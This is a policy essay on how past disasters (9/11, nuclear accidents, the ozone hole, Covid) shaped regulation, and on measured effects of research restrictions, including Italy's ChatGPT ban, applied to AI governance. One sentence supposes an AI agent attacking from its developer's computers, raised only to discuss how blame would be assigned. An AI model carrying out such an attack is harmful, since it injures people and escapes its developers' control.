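In *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* (2011), the political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart calculated the cost of increased US domestic security after the 9/11 attacks. Direct spending between 2001 and 2011 was $690 billion higher, by their calculation, than if it had stayed at its 2001 level. They put indirect costs, such as passengers' time in airport queues, at another $417 billion. The total excludes the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan.

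Officials had reasons to expect worse to come. After the attacks, intelligence agencies estimated that as many as 5,000 al-Qaeda operatives were at large in the United States, and the mayor of New York expected dozens more attacks. By 2005 the FBI had found no true al-Qaeda sleeper cells in the country, but spending kept rising.

Mueller and Stewart see probability neglect in the new department's methods as well as in the public mood. To decide which sites to protect, officials often scored a site's vulnerability and importance out of 80 and the likelihood of an attack out of 20, then added the two scores. An important, vulnerable building that no terrorist would attack could therefore score 80 out of 100. Risk analysts normally multiply the likelihood by the loss, which would have given this building zero. In 2010 the department began installing full-body scanners at airports, at a cost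 of $1.2 billion a year. Government auditors had said a cost-benefit study was important, but Mueller and Stewart found no sign that anyone had done one.

### Was the security spending worth it?

Mueller and Stewart tried to do the calculation themselves. They define the yearly benefit of a security measure as

benefit = probability of a successful attack × loss from the attack × share of the risk removed

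Nobody knows the probability, so they turn the formula round and ask how many attacks would have to threaten the country each year for the benefit to equal the cost:

attacks needed = cost ÷ (loss × share of the risk removed)

They put the cost at $75 billion, the increase in yearly government spending by 2009. They assume that older defences and a more watchful public remove 50 per cent of the risk, and that the new spending removes another 45 per cent. They consider the 45 per cent figure generous, because governments usually adopt the cheapest and most effective measures first. If each attack does $100 million of damage, the result is $75 billion ÷ ($100 million × 0.45), or 1,667 attacks a year.

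| Loss from one attack | Comparable event | Attacks needed to justify the spending |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | A car bomb in Times Square, New York, which failed in 2010 | 1,667 a year |
| $1 billion | | 167 a year |
| $5 billion | The London bombings of 2005 | 33 a year |
| $200 billion | 9/11 | About 5 every 6 years |
| $5 trillion | A nuclear explosion in central Manhattan | 1 every 30 years |

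The calculation measures the 45 per cent reduction against the risk that would exist with no defences at all, which is open to question. Measured against the risk that remained under the older defences, the same reduction would be 90 per cent, which halves every figure in the last column. The spending would still pay for itself only if there were more than 800 Times Square bombs a year.

Defenders of the spending can reply that, as with the Year-2000 repairs, little may have gone wrong because the precautions worked. A count of attacks would then make the most effective defences look the most wasteful. Mueller and Stewart answer that terrorism would approach the level of risk regulators usually consider unacceptable only if the measures were preventing more than 3,000 deaths a year. The plots that police exposed after 9/11 were mostly amateurish, and Mueller and Stewart judge that even if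 all of them had succeeded, they would have killed far fewer people than that. This is persuasive about the plots that came to light, but it doesn't show how many people the measures deterred from plotting at all.

A comparison between countries would help show whether spending on homeland security prevents attacks. Britain faced a greater internal threat than the United States and spent less than half as much in proportion to its size. Mueller and Stewart use Britain to show that politicians can exercise restraint without losing office, but they do not check whether the lower spending led to more attacks.

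The objection about extreme attacks is harder to answer, because the rarest event can outweigh all the others in the calculation. Suppose that, without the new spending, someone expects an attack like the London bombings every year, another 9/11 every 20 years and a nuclear explosion in a city once a century. On Mueller and Stewart's formula, protection against all three is worth about $29 billion a year, far less than it costs. But nobody can tell from past attacks whether the chance of the nuclear explosion is 1 per cent a year or 4 per cent, and at 4 per cent, protection against that alone is worth $90 billion a year, more than the spending costs.

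Mueller and Stewart reply that anyone who fears a nuclear bomb should spend money on stopping nuclear bombs rather than on guarding thousands of buildings against small bombs. This is sound budgeting advice, and it weakens the case for most of the $75 billion, but it doesn't show that the fear behind the spending was excessive.

They also point out that insurers charged only $9,541 a year to cover a $303 million property against terrorism, which implies a yearly chance of attack below one in 30,000. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the federal government had agreed to bear part of the insurers' losses, which would have lowered the price.

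The verdict on total spending also doesn't necessarily apply to each measure. Barriers that protect the cockpit when a pilot opens the door in flight would cost about $13.5 million a year for the whole US fleet. The armed air marshals on some flights cost about $1.2 billion a year, so they would have to remove nearly 90 times as much risk to be equally good value. Mueller and Stewart accept that some measures may pass the test and ask only that officials apply it to each one.

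### Road deaths and false anthrax alarms

Fear also changed what ordinary people did. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued in 2004 that many Americans drove after 9/11 because they were afraid to fly, and that some died as a result. He found 353 more road deaths in the last three months of 2001 than the average for the same months of the previous five years. That is higher than the number of people who died aboard the four hijacked aircraft. In 2006 he estimated that there were about 1,500 additional road deaths in the first 12 months after the attacks.

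Critics doubt that people avoiding flights explains the rise in road deaths. In *Driving Under the Influence (of Stress)* (2009), Jenny Su and colleagues found no clear national switch from flying to driving. They found more road deaths in the Northeast, the region nearest the attacks, and more fatal crashes there in which police cited drivers for alcohol or drugs. They concluded that stress had made people drive worse. In 2012, Gigerenzer and Wolfgang Gaissmaier responded with state-level data showing that driving had increased most where people had plenty of cars and major roads, and that road deaths had risen there too, including in states far from New York.

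Under either explanation, fear caused the deaths, but the policy implications differ. If people drove to avoid flying, honest information about the risks might have saved some of them, but it would have done less for people who drank because of stress.

The airport security introduced after 9/11 may also have added to the death toll. Kuran and Sunstein suspected the same of the security measures that followed the crash of TWA Flight 800. Mueller and Stewart cite an estimate that the new airport security caused 500 or more extra road deaths a year because short-distance travellers drove instead of flying. They cite another estimate that fear and inconvenience together caused 2,300 extra deaths by the end of 2003. All these figures depend on guesses about how many people would have died on the roads without the attacks, so the evidence that deaths rose is stronger than the evidence for how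 much they rose.

In the autumn of 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax bacteria to journalists and politicians on the East Coast, and five people died. *Fear of Bioterrorism and Implications for Public Health Preparedness* (Dworkin, Ma and Golash, 2003) reviewed what the public then sent to the Illinois health department. FBI agents were supposed to screen out threats that were not credible before the department's laboratories accepted samples. Between October and December the laboratories tested 1,496 environmental samples, and none contained anthrax. The samples included coffee creamer, doughnut powder, a frozen dinner and an unopened letter from a married man's lover, which his wife had intercepted and handed over.

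Official warnings seem to have increased the number of samples sent for anthrax testing. On 29 October the attorney general and the director of the FBI told the country to be on "highest alert", and 45 per cent of the samples arrived in the following two weeks. News of real anthrax cases was also appearing then, so the warning was probably only one cause. The laboratories took staff away from other work, but a backlog still built up, which made the people waiting for results more anxious.

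In this small case, alarm directly pulled scientists away from useful work. Dworkin and colleagues report that staff also improved their skills and learned to work closely with the FBI, and they value public alertness because it could reveal a real attack early. Nobody could have known in October that all 1,496 samples would be harmless. The diversion ended within months, but the laws on dangerous pathogens that Congress passed in the same period lasted longer.

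### Three nuclear accidents

Nuclear power is the other standard example of fear holding back a useful technology. On 28 March 1979 a cooling failure partly melted the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The plant released very little radiation, and *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), AI Impacts' list of events that raised concern about various technologies, rates the harm as too small to measure. About 140,000 people still left the area. Officials had contradicted one another about the danger, and *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened 12 days before the accident.

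After the accident at Three Mile Island, a presidential commission led to better operator training and emergency plans. Additional safety rules made reactors more expensive. The United States did not start building another new nuclear plant for decades, but the accident seems to have reinforced a decline that had begun for other reasons, including high interest rates and slower growth in demand for electricity. AI Impacts notes that before the accident, electricity companies had cancelled many planned reactors and regulation was tightening.

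Reactor operators also acted on their own. Within nine months, they had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shows every member how the others perform. Each company had a selfish reason to care about its rivals' safety, because another accident anywhere would hurt them all. After Chernobyl, operators around the world copied the arrangement.

Chernobyl was far worse. On 26 April 1986, an explosion and fire at a reactor in Soviet Ukraine spread radioactive material across Europe. About 30 people died within three months. The World Health Organization has estimated about 9,000 further deaths from cancer, but that figure is disputed. The Soviet government said nothing until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later.

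Within five months of the 1986 Chernobyl accident, governments had adopted two binding conventions. One obliges countries to give early notice of a nuclear accident that could affect others, and the other sets out how they will help one another. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a United Nations body to which both the Soviet Union and the United States belonged, already had experts whom both sides trusted. It had also published voluntary guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985, so its staff had existing text to work from. The conventions dealt only with what to do after an accident, and governments did not agree on a treaty about reactor safety until 1994.

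Individual countries went further. Italy, for example, closed all its nuclear plants after a referendum. Because Chernobyl led to narrow rules internationally but ended the nuclear power industry in one country, we should be cautious about predicting a single response to an AI disaster.

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power that cooled the reactors at Fukushima in Japan. The accident has the highest severity rating on the international scale, the same as Chernobyl, but the IAEA's members agreed only on a non-binding action plan. Conventions on reporting accidents and providing assistance already existed, less radiation reached other countries than after Chernobyl, and several governments resisted compulsory safety reviews. The strong reactions again came from individual countries. Japan shut down all its reactors and later restarted some, while Germany decided to close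 all of its own.

In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2019), Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the German decision led to about 1,100 additional deaths a year from air pollution. By comparison, one model in AI Impacts' list estimates 130 eventual cancer deaths from the Fukushima accident itself. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha used hourly data on power plants and machine learning to predict how each plant would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They compared this prediction with what happened and found that coal plants and imported electricity had replaced most of the nuclear power. They then estimated how much extra air pollution people had breathed and applied standard figures for how pollution affects death rates.

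Those 1,100 deaths are a statistical estimate, and no one can identify the individual victims. The estimate also depends on what Germany would otherwise have done. An earlier government had legislated in 2002 to phase out nuclear power, and Angela Merkel's government had postponed the closures only months before Fukushima. Some of the reactors would have closed anyway, a little later. The closures would be justified on safety grounds only if they prevented accidents with a comparable expected toll. Jarvis and his colleagues found that benefit to be much smaller than the harm from the closures.

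For AI policy, Germany's nuclear closures are more troubling than the American airport queues. The closures seem to have caused harm by increasing the use of coal, which people feared less because they were used to it. A rule that delayed a medical AI system could also cause harm if doctors fell back on a less accurate method.

### The ozone hole and Covid-19

Governments can also act on a danger before it has done much visible harm. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would damage the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. In debates about AI, this would be called a speculative danger. Manufacturers fought regulation for a decade. In May 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, and in 1987 governments signed the Montreal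 Protocol, which has since helped cut the use of ozone-depleting chemicals by 98 per cent from 1990 levels.

The discovery of the ozone hole added urgency to a negotiation that was already under way, but it gets more credit than it deserves. AI Impacts lists the Vienna Convention of 1985, the framework for the Montreal Protocol, among the discovery's results, but governments adopted that convention in March, two months before the scientists published. The United Nations Environment Programme had spent years preparing for an agreement. DuPont, the largest manufacturer of CFCs, came to support international limits as it developed substitutes it could sell. The negotiators had also designed a treaty that could start with partial cuts and tighten as the evidence improved.

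After Covid-19 killed millions of people, governments reached a much weaker agreement. They had already strengthened the rules on reporting outbreaks after SARS, a respiratory disease that spread to many countries in 2003. After the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa, experts called for better preparation, but no new treaty followed. Members of the World Health Organization began work on a pandemic agreement in December 2021 and adopted it in 2025. It has no enforcement powers, the United States stayed out, and negotiators postponed the rules on sharing pathogen samples.

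The COVID-19 pandemic did not quickly lead to limits on risky virus research, although many people suspected that the virus had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan. AI Impacts found no significant change in policy on gain-of-function research by the end of 2023. The US government restricted federal funding for the most dangerous experiments only in May 2025, under a new administration.

### Five conditions for international agreement

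Chernobyl and the ozone hole led quickly to binding international rules, and the other cases did not. Five conditions may explain the difference:

- **Existing institutions.** A body with technical experts and the standing to bring governments together is already at work.
- **Clear attribution.** People can tell what caused the harm.
- **Cross-border harm.** The damage reaches several countries, so each has a direct stake.
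- **Aligned politics.** The main governments and industries see an agreement as in their interest.
- **Available solutions.** Someone has a treaty text, a technical fix or both ready to use.

| Event | Existing institution | Clear cause | Cross-border harm | Aligned politics | Ready solution | International result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Domestic only | No treaty |
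| Ozone hole, 1985 | Yes | Largely | Yes | Yes | Yes | Binding protocol within about two years |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Two binding conventions within five months |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Yes | Yes | Limited | No | Partly | Non-binding plan |
| Covid-19 | Yes | Disputed | Yes | No | Partly | Weak treaty after more than three years |

The pattern looks neat partly because it uses five conditions to explain only five cases. Aligned politics is also hard to separate from success, since the best evidence that governments wanted an agreement is that they made one. The conditions that an observer can check before a crisis are more useful, above all whether an institution and a draft exist. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the think tank Chatham House, supports their importance with partly different cases: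 the financial crisis of 2007–08, a global ransomware attack in 2017 and Covid-19. It concluded that governments respond best to a crisis when they can use institutions, expertise and monitoring that already exist.

AI meets these conditions poorly. Harm from software crosses borders easily, but Wilkinson and colleagues found no international body well placed to handle a global AI crisis. The United States had no incentive to bind its own companies by treaty, and China could not accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights. Responsibility for a disaster could be easy or hard to establish. If an AI agent attacks from its developer's own computers, the developer's records may show exactly what happened, but investigators may argue for years about who was to blame if many companies' systems together cause a financial crash. An AI disaster therefore seems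 more likely to lead to national laws, as Fukushima did, than to a quick treaty.

### How far AI resembles these cases

The response to 9/11 is a good guide to how a frightened legislature behaves. Congress can pass a major law within weeks. It will probably base the law on proposals that officials already have, and may drop the safeguards that once went with them. Lawmakers then find the new powers hard to give up, because a politician who votes to end one will get the blame for the next attack. A legislature could easily repeat all of this after an AI disaster, whether its new law restricted developers or gave the state more control over them.

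The response to 9/11 is a worse guide to what a law passed after an AI accident would contain. After 9/11 the United States had an attacker to blame, and both parties wanted to give the government more power against him. An AI accident may involve no enemy, only a company with customers, investors and lawyers. The comparison is closer if terrorists or a foreign government use AI in an attack. Fear could then lead to more surveillance and military AI, but few new limits on developers at home.

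Governments also want the AI industry to grow. Unlike the terrorists targeted after 9/11, the firms that AI restrictions would affect are ones many countries are counting on for economic growth and military strength. Wilkinson and colleagues see this as one of the main reasons governments had resisted binding limits up to early 2026. They argue that a crisis could overcome the resistance, since crises often lead to regulation, though not reliably good regulation. A government can rescue an industry and regulate it more strictly at almost the same time. Within two weeks of 9/11, Congress had passed a financial rescue for the airlines, and two months later it put the federal government in charge of screening their passengers.

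Nuclear power is a closer match in this respect, because governments had promoted it for decades before the accidents. In *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, the blogger lc (2022) expects a major AI disaster to have similar effects. lc thinks the public would blame the company responsible, and lawmakers would impose obstacles on developers like those drug makers and reactor builders face. One commenter replied that strict regulation of nuclear power had done little to restrict nuclear weapons. Another, the AI safety researcher Rob Bensinger, thought a warning shot could plausibly either delay or hasten advanced AI.

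The point about weapons should worry both sides of the argument about fear, because governments could impose heavy rules on hospitals, universities and small companies while exempting the military and the few laboratories they consider vital to national security. Those rules would slow a good deal of beneficial research and leave the most powerful systems almost untouched.

Alarm may also spread to a neighbouring technology. AI Impacts reports that opposition to genetically modified crops rose by more than ten percentage points in many European countries between 1996 and 1999, after British officials linked "mad cow disease", which had nothing to do with genetic modification, to human deaths. Supermarkets removed modified foods, and national bans led to a lasting near-moratorium in the European Union. AI Impacts also attributes the rise to the cloning of Dolly the sheep in 1997, so it is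 unclear how much either event contributed. Still, people who distrust regulators after one scandal may well stop believing them about other things, and a scandal over chatbots could affect software that reads medical scans.

Mueller and Stewart could use decades of data on how often terrorists attack and how much damage they do. Applying their formula to a catastrophe caused by AI would require guessing both its probability and the share of the risk that a given rule would remove. The formula would still be useful because it would at least show which guess the decision depends on.

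### Disasters that changed little

All these precedents are subject to selection bias. People remember 9/11 and Chernobyl as turning points because so much changed afterwards, and they rarely cite disasters that changed nothing. This can badly distort estimates of how governments react. Suppose 100 shocking events occur and 10 lead to major laws. If historians write about all 10 but only 5 of the other 90, their readers will find that 10 out of 15 events, or 67 per cent, led to major laws, when the true figure is 10 per cent.

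Mueller and Stewart also list terrorist attacks that drew a mild response. In 1983 a suicide bomber in Lebanon killed 241 American servicemen. President Reagan made some speeches, withdrew the troops and won re-election the next year. The bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie in Scotland killed 187 Americans in 1988, and the main response was a patient police investigation. Presidents also reacted with restraint to the first bombing of the World Trade Center in 1993 and to attacks on an American barracks in Saudi Arabia in 1996 and a warship in Yemen in 2000. By comparison, the response to 9/11 was an exception. But 9/11 was also by far the deadliest of these attacks, so the list is not evidence that governments would stay calm after an equally large disaster.

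Mueller and Stewart somewhat overstate how calm the response was. Congress passed an aviation security law in 1990, after the Lockerbie bombing, and a broad anti-terrorism law in 1996, after the Oklahoma City bombing. Whether a disaster "changed nothing" depends on how large a change must be to count.

Similar scandals can also lead to a national law in one case and not in another. In 1964 the public learned that doctors in New York had injected elderly patients with live cancer cells without their consent. Congress held hearings and some hospitals set up review committees, according to AI Impacts, but no national law followed. In 1972 the press exposed the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers had left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Two years later Congress passed a law that led to ethical review of federally funded research on people. Either case alone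 would give a misleading picture of how reliably research scandals bring reform.

The AI Impacts list includes a few events with weak results, but it is a set of examples and cannot be used to estimate how often warnings lead to laws. For that, researchers would have to choose events by a rule that ignores what governments did next, such as every industrial accident above a certain death toll. For AI, they could rank incidents by severity first and only then check which ones changed the law.

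## Measured effects of fear and restriction on research

When a disaster leads to a new law, scientists who have to follow it often complain that it slows their work. Checking this means estimating how much they would have achieved without the law. Researchers have tried to do so for dangerous pathogens, embryonic stem cells, medical scanners, surgical implants and, in Italy, ChatGPT.

Most of these studies used difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group. Suppose a law restricts research on one virus, and papers about it fall from 100 a year to 80, while papers about a similar, unrestricted virus rise from 100 to 110. The estimated loss is 30 papers a year rather than 20, because the first field would presumably have grown by 10 as well. The method works only if the two fields would have changed by the same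 amount without the law, and if the law didn't affect the second field. If a scientist switches from the restricted virus to the other one, the estimate counts her papers twice, as a loss in the first field and as growth in the second.

A fall in the number of papers from one field or country also cannot show whether a restriction slowed research or redirected it. Research has slowed if scientists learn less from the same money and effort, and it has been redirected if they learn about as much as before, but about another question, in another place or by another method.

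### Pathogens after the anthrax letters

American controls on dangerous pathogens began after a man with ties to a white supremacist group ordered plague bacteria by post in 1995, as Morse recounts in *Pathogen Security* (2015). No law stopped him. The first rules, which Morse helped design, covered only laboratories that sent or received the listed organisms, known as select agents. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the PATRIOT Act barred some people, including anyone with a serious criminal conviction, from handling select agents. A 2002 law required every laboratory that held them to register with the government and submit its staff to security checks.

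Dias and colleagues (2010) examined research on anthrax and Ebola before and after these laws, and compared it with research on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the laws did not cover. Morse reports that funding for the regulated organisms rose, scientists published more papers about them, and more newcomers joined the field, although many soon left. But scientists published far fewer papers per million dollars of funding.

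| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Change | Change relative to *Klebsiella* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | −82% | −73% |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | −57% | −34% |
| *Klebsiella* (unregulated) | 26 | 17 | −35% | |

The last column adjusts for the general rise in the cost of research. For *Klebsiella*, the number of papers per million dollars fell from 26 to 17, which is 65 per cent of the earlier level. If the number for anthrax had fallen by the same proportion, a million dollars would have paid for about 11 papers. It paid for 3, or 73 per cent fewer. For Ebola, a million dollars would have paid for about 9 papers but paid for 6, or 34 per cent fewer.

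The Ebola result is weak evidence because it depends on how the decline is measured. Ebola research lost 8 papers per million dollars and *Klebsiella* research lost 9, so the regulated Ebola field did slightly better in absolute terms but worse proportionally. The proportional comparison is fairer because the fields started at different levels. Anthrax research did worse than *Klebsiella* research on both measures.

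The fall may also have causes other than the new rules. Morse objects that Dias and colleagues did not consider what kind of research the money paid for, or the rising cost of laboratory animals and high-security laboratories. Shurtleff, Garza and colleagues (2012), in *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress*, describe how tests of vaccines and treatments compete with basic research for the same scarce space. Tests that meet the standards for official approval need more staff and far more documentation. A million dollars spent on them might produce a useful vaccine but only one paper, so counting papers would make the money look wasted.

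Even so, scientists described specific delays. In Grant's *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, Lisa Hensley, a virologist at a US Army laboratory, said that in 1998 she waited about a month for permission to enter the highest-security laboratory. After the new rules, newcomers waited six to nine months to start training in a less secure one. Her team also spent nine months trying to get a German institute's sample of a virus that had killed an American soldier. In surveys from 2004 and 2005 that Morse cites, about 40 per cent of select agent researchers said they had used research money for compulsory security upgrades.

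It is harder to measure what the rules achieved. Between 2004 and 2010 laboratories reported no thefts of select agents, and investigators confirmed only one loss in 3,412 shipments, but nobody has a comparable record from before the laws. Laboratory rules also do not stop people trained in microbiology from isolating many of these organisms from nature.

Few of the scientists wanted to abolish the controls. In a later survey, 93 per cent agreed that the government should regulate select agents. A more common complaint was that the same rules applied to every organism on the list, however dangerous. In 2010 President Obama ordered officials to identify the most dangerous ones, and they chose 13 for stricter security.

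### Embryonic stem cells after 2001

In August 2001 President Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. Federal money could pay for work on cell lines that already existed, but not for creating or studying new ones. States, companies and charities faced no such limits on what they could fund. The restriction arose from ethical objections to destroying embryos to obtain the cells, not from fear of disaster, but it still shows what scientists do when their main funder withdraws from part of a promising field.

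In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) counted the later American and foreign papers that cited 16 important early papers on stem cells. They did the same for early papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes that scientists had also discovered in the late 1990s and that the policy did not cover. This let them check whether American research fell further behind foreign research in stem cells than in RNA interference.

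After the policy, American research was 35 to 40 per cent below the expected level. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, and it then shrank. Scientists at the 25 leading universities recovered almost completely, partly by finding other funders. Scientists with foreign partners also did better than those without.

The estimate probably overstates the loss to science as a whole. Suppose an American laboratory would have published an experiment but leaves it to a partner in Israel. The American total falls by one and the foreign total rises by one, so the gap between them widens by two, although no research has been lost. The estimate also measures a loss against expectations rather than against earlier funding. Clinton's officials had invited grant applications but never paid any grants, so Bush's policy provided the first federal money for this research.

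In *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (2015), Vakili, McGahan and colleagues found that restrictions had no significant effect on the total amount of American research. They counted 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells published up to 2010. Researchers in the United States contributed to 34 per cent of them. Their share of papers on RNA interference was the same, and their share of other stem cell research was lower, at 29 per cent.

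These findings conflict less than they seem to. Vakili and colleagues also found that American scientists lagged in the early years. But researchers worldwide published only 42 papers in the first five years after the discovery, so an early loss hardly shows in the total for the decade. An early delay can still matter if later treatments depend on the delayed research, and neither team measured treatments.

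State governments replaced much of the missing federal money, providing $250 million in 2007. Research became concentrated in the states that paid, with California alone producing 30 per cent of publications. A scientist who used both federal money and unapproved cell lines had to keep two separate laboratories. A count of papers would not include that expense, so the recovery may have cost more than it appears.

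Restrictions that reached beyond one funder seem to have had a larger effect. Vakili and colleagues identified ten countries, including Germany, Italy and Japan, where laws or cultural norms constrained research on human embryonic stem cells. Those countries contributed to 28 per cent of other stem cell papers but only 11 per cent of papers on human embryonic stem cells. Countries with flexible policies contributed to 43 per cent of other stem cell papers and 54 per cent of papers on human embryonic stem cells. Some of the difference may reflect scientists' own ethical views, but much of the research probably moved to countries that allowed it.

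### The scanner scandal of 2009

Public alarm can also increase research. In October 2009 a Los Angeles hospital admitted that it had given 206 patients up to eight times the normal dose of radiation. Its staff had wrongly set up a CT scanner, which combines many X-ray images into a detailed picture of the inside of the body. The *New York Times* ran a series on the dangers of medical radiation, Congress held a hearing, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found about 385 overexposed patients at six hospitals.

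In *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (2019), the economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo studied what manufacturers did next by dividing patents on radiation scanners into 140 narrow classes. Eight safety classes covered ways to control radiation or prevent faults, and the rest served as the comparison group. After 2010, each safety class had about 3.4 patents a year, some 110 per cent more than the roughly 1.6 expected from the earlier trend.

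Safety patents dipped slightly in 2009 and 2010, perhaps because companies were waiting for the FDA's conclusions, and the increase became statistically significant only in 2013. Someone who measured only the first year might have concluded that the scandal had discouraged research. The numbers per class are also small, so the exact percentage is less certain than the direction.

Galasso and Luo checked whether companies had moved engineers from other scanner research to safety. They repeated the comparison with more distant technologies and with companies that did not work on both. They concluded that such transfers could explain at most 31 per cent of the increase, so most of it was additional research. Companies also introduced about 30 per cent more new radiation scanners and similar devices than expected, though this estimate falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance.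 The growth came from products whose applications to the FDA mentioned radiation dose.

Some of the new features were simple, such as an alarm when an operator chose too high a dose. Others revived a method, known to engineers since the 1970s, that builds a clear image from much less radiation by improving a first guess step by step. At that time, this method took about 45 minutes to compute one slice of an image, while the one manufacturers adopted took 30 seconds. After 2010 manufacturers invested heavily in the slower method, which could cut the dose by up to 80 or 90 per cent. Faster computers helped, so the scandal was not the only cause. But the simple alarms had needed no breakthrough, and manufacturers introduced them only after the scandal.

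The scandal also reduced use of the technology. Among patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, the number of high-radiation scans fell by about 20 per cent relative to other scans and had not recovered by 2017. Some patients may have missed a diagnosis they needed, while others may have avoided a pointless scan, since by one estimate about 30 per cent of CT scans were unnecessary. Galasso and Luo did not estimate which effect was larger, so it is unclear whether the alarm improved patients' health overall.

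In the published version of *Risk-Mitigating Technologies*, Galasso and Luo found that large and small firms increased their patenting about equally, but large firms brought out new products much faster.

### Lawsuits over medical implants

Galasso and Luo found the opposite result for medical implants. Around 1990, artificial jaw joints made by Vitek were failing in large numbers. Vitek went bankrupt, so patients sued DuPont, the chemical company that had supplied a material used in the joints. DuPont stood to gain little from such sales compared with what it could lose. Suppose a supplier earns $1 million a year from implant makers and faces a 1 per cent chance each year of a $500 million legal bill. Its expected legal bill is $5 million a year, so it will stop selling, even if the implants are worth far more than that to patients.

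DuPont and other suppliers did withdraw. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, found that patents on implants fell by 36 per cent relative to patents on other medical devices. They left out jaw and breast implants, the two products at the centre of the lawsuits, so the fall was in products such as heart valves and artificial hips. Patenting by American implant makers also fell relative to patenting by foreign ones, who could buy from other suppliers more easily. This suggests that the fall was due largely to the shortage of materials rather than to patients losing interest in implants.

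In this case research slowed. Galasso and Luo found little sign that patents rose for other medical devices, as they would have if companies had moved the work there. They estimated the cost of the missing devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, without subtracting the injuries that some of those devices might have caused. In 1998 Congress protected suppliers from lawsuits if they had no part in designing or making the implant. Patenting recovered gradually, four to five years after that law and more than a decade after Vitek's bankruptcy.

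Lawsuits against the company that made the faulty product seem to do less damage. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) followed 45 leading medical device makers from 1995 to 2020. While a company was fighting a large group of lawsuits, which took about seven years on average, it was roughly 40 per cent less likely to seek approval for a new product in the same category. Its work in other categories did not decline, it kept filing patents, and it began introducing new products again soon after the lawsuits ended. Devices introduced during and after the lawsuits were also safer than earlier ones. A seven-year delay is serious for patients waiting for a better device, but the effect is much narrower than the loss of materials for a whole industry.

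### Italy's ChatGPT ban

The first well-studied restriction on modern AI came from Italy's data protection authority, which ruled on 31 March 2023 that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a huge scale to train ChatGPT. OpenAI blocked access for Italian users and restored it about four weeks later.

David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky published *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) within three weeks of Italy's ban on ChatGPT. They followed more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about 50 per cent in the first two business days of the ban and then recovered. Critics of AI regulation could easily quote that figure as the effect of a ban without mentioning how briefly the drop lasted.

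The later version of the study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), produced different results. Kreitmeir and Raschky expanded the sample to more than 36,000 users and measured the quality of code as well as the quantity. Less experienced programmers briefly did better during the ban, while experienced ones did worse on routine tasks. Monash University's summary of the project, published under the same title, suggests this was because ChatGPT often produced faulty answers that people without expert knowledge found hard to spot. Experts could correct these answers quickly, while beginners might spend hours trying to make them work.

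*Beyond Code* (2025), by another team, used the same ban to compare the weekly activity of 88,022 programmers in Italy, France and Portugal before, during and after it. Access to ChatGPT raised their productivity by 6.4 per cent and their knowledge sharing by 9.6 per cent. These averages could hide opposite effects on beginners and experts, so they do not necessarily contradict the 2024 findings. But they do not support a lasting loss of anything like 50 per cent.

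All these estimates are of limited use for judging a longer or broader AI ban. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also relied on OpenAI's technology, still worked in Italy, and programmers could try to get round the block on ChatGPT. Four weeks is also too short for people to abandon projects or move abroad. Coding tools have become much more capable since 2023, so a similar ban today would probably be more disruptive. GitHub activity also measures only programming, which is one part of scientific research.

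### Why some responses slowed research and others did not

The most important factor seems to be whether people could escape the burden by making something safer. A scanner company that reduced radiation had a better product to sell, because hospitals wanted to reassure their patients. Anthrax laboratories had to do much the same paperwork however careful they were. DuPont had even fewer options because it did not design the jaw joints. Its surest way to avoid being sued was to stop supplying the material.

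The number of papers a field produces equals its funding divided by the cost of each paper. The cost of an anthrax paper rose nearly sixfold after 2002, yet scientists published more of them, so funding must have grown by even more. Both the number of papers and the cost of each are needed to see that the field grew while becoming less efficient. The government could have spent the added money on diseases that kill more people. In stem cell research, states and charities replaced much of the missing federal money. Implant makers needed materials rather than money, and they could not quickly replace their suppliers.

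This explanation fits the cases well, but there are only a few of them, and researchers tend to study restrictions that start on a known date and affect a field with a convenient comparison group. A general mood of caution that discourages students from entering a field for 20 years could do more damage than any of the restrictions described here, but it would be much harder to detect.

The cases suggest looking at how an AI rule's costs fall on different projects. If a safety review cost $200,000 for every AI system, whatever its risks, it would add 0.2 per cent to the cost of a company's $100 million project and 50 per cent to the cost of a hospital's $400,000 project. The rule would barely slow the company but might end the hospital's research. A review that cost less for less dangerous systems would do less harm to medicine, and developers would have a reason to build safer systems if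 passing the review won them customers. Public money for safety research could also offset some of the cost, as it did for anthrax.

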